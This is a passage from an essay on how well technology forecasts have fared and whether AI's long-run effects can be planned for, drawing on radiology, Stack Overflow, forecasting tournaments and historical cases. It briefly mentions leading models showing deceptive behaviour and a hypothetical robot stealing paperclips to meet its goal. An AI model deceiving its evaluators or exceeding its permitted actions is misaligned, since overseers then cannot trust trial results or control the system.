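American hospitals went on hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists had become one of the best-paid groups of doctors. By then regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology. But Mousa found that the tools often did worse in new hospitals than in tests, that insurers and regulators were wary of letting them work alone, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. Demand for radiologists may also have held up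 because faster reading makes it practical to order more scans.

Hinton said in 2025 that his remark had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. Read that way, the remark was a partly correct forecast of AI's capabilities. It was still bad career advice, because a doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified around 2021, during a shortage of radiologists.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

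Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly ask and answer each other's questions. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the site's moderators banned answers written by the chatbot. They did so because they feared a flood of plausible but wrong answers, but the larger problem turned out to be that people stopped posting.

In a 2024 paper, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to those sites. Good questions declined along with poor ones, so ChatGPT was not replacing only the trivial ones.

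The decline in public questions matters beyond one website, because a public answer helps everyone who later has the same problem, and language models learned to program partly from such answers. Few people seem to have predicted the decline, and the site's moderators were worried about the opposite. But by late 2022, anyone who expected programmers to get good answers privately could have worked out that they would ask fewer questions in public.

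### Do the errors lean one way?

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania argues that the prediction that AI would improve very fast has been correct so far, but the prediction that it would transform the world has not. The scored forecasts partly support his view.

The evidence on forecasts of AI capabilities is fairly good. Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 tournament and the institute's panel all guessed too low on most AI questions, and nobody picked those questions in hindsight to make a point. But the direction of the error depends on who was forecasting. "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred, as did Simon and Newell. The many low guesses since 2021 are also not independent of one another, as the tournament showed.

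Astral Codex Ten reports that experts disagree about what to conclude from this. Some see one big correlated error, which even good forecasters will inevitably make sometimes, and expect them to do better later. Others think the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past works badly for AI, and that relying on a single big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, has worked better.

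A forecast can start from a good central idea and still give a doubtful date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain, and got a date for AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges most of her assumptions sound but her date about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so this judgment compares her forecast with newer ones.

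The evidence that forecasts of AI's effects come too early is much weaker. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed, including Hinton's and one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 31 of 59 as right since 2018. The revenue forecast for 2025 was too low. Predictions that put a date on upheaval at work have tended to be too early, which fits the slow reorganisation of factories around electric motors. However, too few have been scored to show how early they usually are.

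### How far informed people still differ

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the future of AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says the two disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50.

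Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI could speed up its own improvement without more computing power. Better AI would find more efficient ways to use the same chips, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks that companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this process would go far before stalling.

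Erdil's 20 per cent is odds of one to four, so a piece of evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would bring Erdil to 50 per cent. Both agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil is the sceptic in this debate, but he would count as an optimist about speed in many others, because his median date for full automation is 2040, ten years before the panel's median expert expects AGI.

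Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society come more from different views of technological history than from technical disagreements. This only partly explains the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, which is about something AI companies could measure. Until the companies measure it, though, the two have to rely on a general sense of how technologies develop.

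Individual forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. During 2025 he had moved it later, towards the forecast of a rival group at FutureSearch. Anyone who had planned around one of these dates would have had to revise the plan within the year.

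Some of the disagreement should soon shrink. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI has become good at forecasting, another capability that people disagreed about. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

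In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters by Brier score, where lower is better. The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend, the institute predicted that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. The institute's prediction was only a few months out, and Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

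One weakness of that result is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the comparison in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticises the questions, some of which anyone with a sports or weather database could answer. The criticism is reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters.

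The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly by giving them the same new questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them (Metaculus (2026)). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson (2026)) gives the scores of the ten best bots, as a team, against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

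| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individuals are still human. But in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

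Good short-range forecasts used to take a skilled team several weeks. A government or company can now get them in minutes, on as many questions as it likes. That could help planners notice sooner when their assumptions fail, even if they cannot forecast any further ahead.

Planners usually want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real economy.

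Like people, AI systems have tended to underestimate AI, and no one knows how well they forecast decades ahead. Researchers could test that without waiting fifty years by training a model only on old documents and asking it about events that have since happened. The model would have to contain no later knowledge, and the researchers would need to find enough measured long-run effects to test it on.

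## Does the record show that AI's long run cannot be planned?

The history of earlier technologies is good evidence against detailed long-range plans for AI. It is weaker evidence against all planning, because people can often take useful precautions when they know roughly what could go wrong but not how or when.

The argument that nobody can plan AI's long-run effects has four premises: people did not foresee the largest effects of earlier general-purpose technologies, they could not have foreseen them, AI is like those technologies, and planning requires foreseeing particular effects. Tyler Cowen, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are its best-known defenders, though none states it in this form.

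### Did anyone foresee the largest effects?

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues mainly from the history of printing. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen thinks nobody at the start foresaw any of this. He makes the same point about fire, though its first users left no record of what they expected.

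Some people foresaw part of what printing would do. By 1486 the archbishop of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, required printers to get approval for books translated into German, because he feared how ordinary readers might interpret them. He was right that cheap books could weaken the Church's control over doctrine, but nothing suggests that he expected the Reformation, which began about thirty years later.

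Later technologies have a similarly mixed record. Nobody in 1859 connected burning lamp fuel with a warmer climate, and nobody in 1930 suspected that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. But doctors warned about leaded gasoline before most drivers had bought any, and scientists forecast global warming decades ahead. Cowen's claim is roughly right about a technology's earliest years, but people often learn a lot before the largest effects arrive.

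Governments can examine the reasoning behind a forecast, which helps answer an objection Cowen could raise, that a correct forecast is useless if nobody can pick it out from the wrong ones. Only about a third of the effects that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein forecast came true, so a government that acted on all their forecasts would have been wrong about twice as often as right. But the warnings about lead and carbon dioxide rested on measurements that other scientists could repeat, while predictions of human hibernation had no comparable evidence.

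### Could anyone have foreseen them?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that predicting the course of history is logically impossible. He reasoned, in a passage vmasrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", so nobody can predict the history that depends on that knowledge. For example, an engineer in 1900 who could describe a transistor well enough to work out its effects would already have invented it.

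Popper held that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. It still allows predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, such as those that economists make. Jevons's record fits this limit, since he was right about the demand for coal and wrong about the inventions that might replace it.

The essay uses Popper against longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter especially. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to an earlier essay in the series. He pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists make long-run predictions, and argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem. vmasrani answers that climate scientists use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasters extend trends, which stop, just as a child who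 is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

This contrast is only partial. Scientists forecasting global warming also had to extend a trend in how much fuel people would burn, and most of their error came from doing so. Their forecasts were still good enough to act on. Farmer and Lafond likewise showed how to extend trends in the cost of technologies and calculate a margin of error. Popper's argument is stronger against predictions of AI's effects on politics or culture, where forecasters have neither physical laws nor long series of measurements.

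Hindsight makes it hard to judge what people could have foreseen, because old clues look clearer once we know how things turned out. Eunice Foote's 1856 remark about carbon dioxide seems prophetic now, but her contemporaries had little reason to pick it out from thousands of other scientific observations.

The choice of cases can mislead in the opposite direction. Writers retell the history of kerosene because the outcome is surprising, but they rarely write about refrigerators, which kept food cold as their makers promised. Suppose informed people foresaw the main effects of 60 technologies out of 100. A writer who wanted striking examples would choose from the other 40, and after reading ten of them, a reader might conclude that nobody can foresee a technology's main effects.

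Considering only the "largest effects" also biases the argument towards surprises. An observer in 1859 could have predicted cheaper light and the end of whale-oil lamps, but the argument leaves out these effects because petroleum later had larger ones. Cowen can fairly answer that planners most need to know about the largest effects. Still, the scored forecasts of social effects were poor but did too well to support the claim that nobody can foresee such effects.

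### Is AI like the earlier technologies?

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that Cowen never justifies his choice of reference class. AI looks safe if it is classed with the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none of which killed humanity, but deadly if it is classed with the dozen or so cases Alexander counts in which a more intelligent species replaced the one it came from.

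The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for small samples, puts the chance of something happening next time at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) if it happened in s of n past cases. With no disasters in 100 inventions, the chance is 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. With 12 replacements in 12 cases, it is 13 in 14, or about 93 per cent. Alexander endorses neither comparison, and the one with species is especially loose, since no early human species designed its successor. But he is right that anyone who relies on one reference class has to explain why it is better than the others.

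Fisher and Severini trace such choices to people's views of history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Confidence varies within each camp. Ray Kurzweil considers the transformation inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it likely. Among the skeptics, Theodore Modis makes long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off, while the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that such forecasts deserve much weight.

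Cowen, Erdil and Besiroglu do not fit well into either camp, because they expect AI to change the world enormously but doubt that anyone can foresee the details well enough to steer it. Erdil and Besiroglu even forecast explosive economic growth.

According to Fisher and Severini, transformationalists must show that machines can be intelligent, that past patterns of technological change are a guide to the distant future, and that innovation will keep speeding up instead of meeting ever harder obstacles. That is a lot to establish with certainty, but someone who claims only a serious chance of transformation has much less to prove. For example, giving the three claims chances of 90, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, would produce a combined chance of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or just under a third. Cowen must also defend his expectation that AI will be as unpredictable as printing,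 since it too is a judgement about history.

Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments will race to be first if they expect it. This would be the reverse of the forecasts Merton described, which prevent their own fulfilment. It would also mean that AI's future depends partly on choices people are making now.

Writers who think AI is unlike earlier technologies often point out that few companies can build the most advanced models. CFCs were easier to control because they had few producers, and the same could be true of AI. Besiroglu told Patel that if the important changes happened inside a few labs, those labs' decisions would matter a great deal, but he expects most change to come from many firms responding to economic pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep the number of developers small,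 because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling.

Unlike lamp oil, AI systems can also act by themselves. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how automated border patrols might accidentally fire on one another and start a war that nobody chose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most dangerous behaviour, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

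That safeguard works only if a system later behaves as it did during its trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

A third claimed difference is speed. Besiroglu said that faster change would make it harder to predict the world ten years ahead. It would also worsen what Clarke and Whittlestone call the pacing problem, in which governments fall behind new technologies because companies know more, pay better salaries and lobby against new rules. But faster change would also bring long-run effects sooner. If effects that took a century with petroleum took twenty years with AI, many of today's decision-makers would have to live with the results.

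For planning, the most important difference between AI and past technologies is that AI might lock in its owners' values indefinitely. Some people expect this because computers can copy information exactly. Besiroglu replies that information on the internet often disappears quickly as links stop working. Erdil adds that values lasting millions of years would be unprecedented.

Neither reply is strong. Web pages mostly vanish because nobody bothers to preserve them, whereas a dictatorship would carefully maintain the systems that kept it in power. The lack of permanent lock-in so far is evidence against future lock-in only if AI resembles earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute. Patel suggested that societies might also stop changing once people had invented nearly everything they could. Besiroglu agreed that this would make lock-in more likely but saw nothing anyone could do today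 to improve the outcome.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that both sides may be right about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the job market in 2035, but AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

### Does planning require foreseeing particular effects?

To illustrate the difficulty, Besiroglu cites the economist Robin Hanson's question of what someone in the 1500s could have done, with the knowledge of the time, to make today's world better. Besiroglu thinks we are in an even worse position, because far more will change before technology stops advancing than has changed since the 1500s. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill similarly suggest that people in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked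 the value of science.

At least one person in the 1500s seems to have given good long-term advice. When Richard Fox, the bishop of Winchester, planned to found a college for monks at Oxford, his fellow bishop Hugh Oldham warned that they might live to see the monks' downfall and urged him to support learning instead. Fox founded Corpus Christi College in 1517. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries within twenty-five years, but the college still teaches students.

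The story comes from Holinshed's *Chronicles*, printed in 1587, so a later writer may have improved Oldham's words with hindsight. It is also one remembered success among many forgotten failures. But it shows what a reasonable answer to Hanson might look like, because Oldham could judge that learning would probably stay useful without predicting telescopes or vaccines.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked a related question on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whether we could improve history by sending a message to people in 1700. He thinks we probably could, for example by telling them lessons that later generations learned the hard way. Unlike Hanson's question, Christiano's gives people in the past some of our knowledge. If he is right that this would help, ignorance was a large part of what limited them, and people can plan to reduce ignorance.

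### Near-term good and flexible institutions

Besiroglu advises concentrating on the near term, where people can more predictably do good. Erdil would discount the distant future because it is hard to influence, although he does not think future people matter less.

How heavily to discount the long run depends on how quickly the effects of an action fade. Suppose an action does good worth v in its first year, and its benefit has a chance q of surviving from each year to the next. The expected total is v + vq + vq² + …, or v ÷ (1 − q). If q is 0.95, the total is 20v, and the first twenty years supply 64 per cent of it. If q is 0.999, the total is 1,000v, and the first twenty years supply only 2 per cent. Besiroglu's advice therefore makes sense if effects fade quickly, but lock-in could make some of them last much longer. The calculation also assumes that the effect stays good for as long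 as it lasts, which nobody can guarantee.

Erdil recommends some preparation. He suggests making today's AI systems value happiness and dislike suffering, improving institutions, and building the capacity to intervene if something goes wrong later, though he admits that he does not know how to build that capacity. He objects only to detailed plans, which is much narrower than claiming that nobody can plan.

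A government can prepare for a few outcomes that would be very hard to reverse, such as a deadly engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship, without predicting AI's path over fifty years. But it has to show that each outcome is a real possibility and that its precautions would make the outcome less likely.

Planners can also watch for trouble and decide later. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks people should usually wait until problems appear, except perhaps where acting early gives them unusual leverage. Waiting worked with CFCs but not with lead, which did permanent harm. Monitoring is enough only if warning signs appear before the damage is permanent and somebody has the authority to act on them.

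### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard acted unusually early on a danger he foresaw. In 1933, five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, he realised that a chain reaction could release enormous energy. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, he urged physicists in other countries to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb.

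Enrico Fermi, who was working on fission in New York, at first dismissed a chain reaction as a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. By Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to keep its results secret and published them in the spring of 1939. Within weeks, German scientists had alerted their government.

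Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy may have kept them from noticing their mistake, but the German project had many other problems, so nobody can say how much difference the secrecy made.

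Szilard could foresee the danger because it followed from physics and he could see who might exploit it. He did not foresee where his efforts would lead. In 1939 he helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the warning helped start the American project. By July 1945 he was petitioning against dropping the American bombs on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. His experience is evidence that people can usefully act early against a specific danger, but it also supports Erdil's doubts about predicting the results.

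### What ended slavery

Patel offers the abolition of slavery as a case of people deliberately improving the distant future. British abolitionists in the 1700s persuaded the public that slavery was wrong, and the British Empire then used its power against it. Patel sees no reason in principle why slavery could not have lasted until today. He fears that AI could lead to something similar, with trillions of digital minds suffering as they work.

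Erdil credits the Industrial Revolution with ending slavery, which he says it made inefficient while also changing people's values. Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s although Britain could not force it to. The economy also came to depend less on dangerous plantation work that few people would do for pay. Erdil accepts that chance events can decide which languages or religions spread, but he thinks deeper economic forces ended slavery. He does not believe slavery would have lasted a thousand years even if the Mongols had conquered more of the world and introduced it everywhere.

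Patel replied that enslaved people made up about a fifth of the Roman population and did more than farm work. A historian he had interviewed argued that Rome's developed economy made slavery so common.

American history also counts against Erdil's explanation. Planters paid rising prices for enslaved people in the decades before the Civil War, so they evidently still expected slavery to stay profitable, and it took a war to end slavery. The Russian example is mixed too, because defeat by Britain and France in the Crimean War helped convince the tsar that Russia had to reform. But industry helped the North win the Civil War, so economic change mattered even where it did not make slavery unprofitable. Economic growth probably made abolition easier without making it inevitable.

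The abolitionists campaigned for decades for laws against a harm they could already see, and they did not need a forecast of the twenty-first century to do so. Their campaign fits Besiroglu's advice to do good in the near term, but it also produced a lasting change, and they did not wait for economic forces to bring it about.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that even such apparently good actions can be relied on to turn out well. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" distinguished two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects. EA Forum's *Cluelessness* explains them with examples.

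Suppose Amy stops to chat with a friend she meets in the street. The delay changes whom they each meet afterwards, and eventually which people are born. One of those people might become a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely if Amy walks on. In cases like this, called simple cluelessness, the possibilities cancel out, so she can ignore them.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons for and against an action and nobody can weigh them. Faster economic growth might make people more patient and generous, or it might worsen climate change. Someone deciding whether to promote growth cannot assume these effects are equal, and has no reliable way to tell which is larger. Keeping options open for later generations raises the same difficulty, because it does good only if they use those options well.

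Stefan Schubert replied in a 2022 blog post that there are "pockets of predictability". Most actions may have unpredictable long-run effects, but people can look for the few with predictable effects and concentrate on those. The rise of carbon dioxide was one such pocket. Extinction is another, but only in the sense that an extinct species stays extinct.

Schubert's reply will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether an action improves the whole future, but governments rarely need to know that. Most citizens would agree that their grandchildren should survive and be free to choose their own leaders, and a policy that makes this more likely is worth considering even if nobody can say what will happen in ten thousand years.

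### Why unpredictability favours neither speed nor delay

If nobody can foresee AI's effects, nobody can foresee that they will be good, so unpredictability alone does not support Cowen's conclusion that "we should take the plunge" with AI. Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, and people would be right to worry. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

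Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot each have that chance, since at most one of them can be true. Complete ignorance therefore does not produce a usable probability for disaster or success. Alexander was relying on his own thinking about AI when he put the risk of extinction at 33 per cent.

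*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads Cowen more charitably, as arguing that our civilisation depends on staying optimistic and letting people act under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. That attitude has served many countries well, but mostly where people could correct their mistakes. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* draws the more balanced conclusion that radical uncertainty should temper both optimism and pessimism.

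Cowen also favors going ahead because he thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, waiting could let China take the lead, and international cooperation is not realistic. These reasons could justify speed if correct, but they are also predictions, and none follows from the unpredictability of technology.

Erdil's case for speed also depends on a claim about AI's long-run benefits. He estimates that each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million or more people whom advanced AI could have saved. At $10 million per life, a value sometimes used in rich countries, the loss would be a thousand trillion dollars. But only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the estimate is too high even if AI could prevent every death. Besiroglu gives a lower estimate of tens of trillions of dollars in lost consumption for each year of delay, but he too assumes that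 full automation would make people vastly richer. Both men had founded a company that aims to automate all work, so they also had a commercial interest in speed.

Erdil also doubts that a pause would make AI safer. He argues that researchers limited to the computing power of 2016 would have discovered almost nothing that helps control today's models. That may be true of technical research, but governments could use a pause to write laws, train inspectors and agree on tests, none of which requires larger models.

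Delay has risks of its own. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson writes that people in the past would probably have voted against most of the changes that were coming if they had understood them. His example is nuclear energy, which the public rejected after forming an unusually vivid picture of its future. Fossil fuels supplied much of the power that nuclear plants could have generated, so this caution added to global warming.

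### Policies that allow for surprise

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from AI, because there is no useful reference class and no precise model. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Many of their proposals, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI turns out. They call these "no regret" policies.

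Some of their other advice is riskier. They recommend promoting competition and openly available models so that no single company or government has too much power, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For similar reasons, they oppose limiting how many organisations can build powerful AI. Such limits would help against superintelligence but would concentrate power if AI develops like earlier technologies.

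The economist Joshua Gans agrees in his Project Syndicate commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI's unintended consequences may be difficult to reverse. He rejects a pause and recommends more small-scale experiments, which could reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them. Others favour pacing, or slowing development enough for testing and regulation to keep up. Geoffrey Hinton took this view in 2023, when he said companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

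Each of these policies still requires some foresight.

| Policy | What planners must foresee | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Which people and systems need protection | The harm is too sudden or permanent for recovery |
| Small experiments | What kinds of harm to look for | The harm appears slowly, or only when use is widespread |
| Pacing | Which advances need extra time | Competitors do not slow down, or nobody uses the time well |
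| Limits on who can build powerful AI | Who might misuse it | The knowledge spreads anyway, or the permitted few misuse it |

Past cases show which harms small experiments can reveal. The garage trial that Henderson proposed for leaded gasoline might have revealed harm to workers before the public breathed the fumes. But no trial of refrigerators in a few kitchens could have shown that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, because the damage depended on worldwide emissions. A company that tests an AI assistant in one office will likewise learn little about what happens when millions of assistants interact.

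Pacing can support resilience by giving slow institutions more time, but it is harder to justify to people who do not share the fears behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle protects the public from rules based on speculation, but it can also keep a harmful product on the market, as a similar demand for proof did with leaded gasoline.

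Better evidence would make this conflict easier to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make gathering evidence a main goal of AI policy and to require companies to report failures. They point out that researchers know very little about how criminals and other hostile groups use AI, and that the AI Incident Database depends on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not cover.
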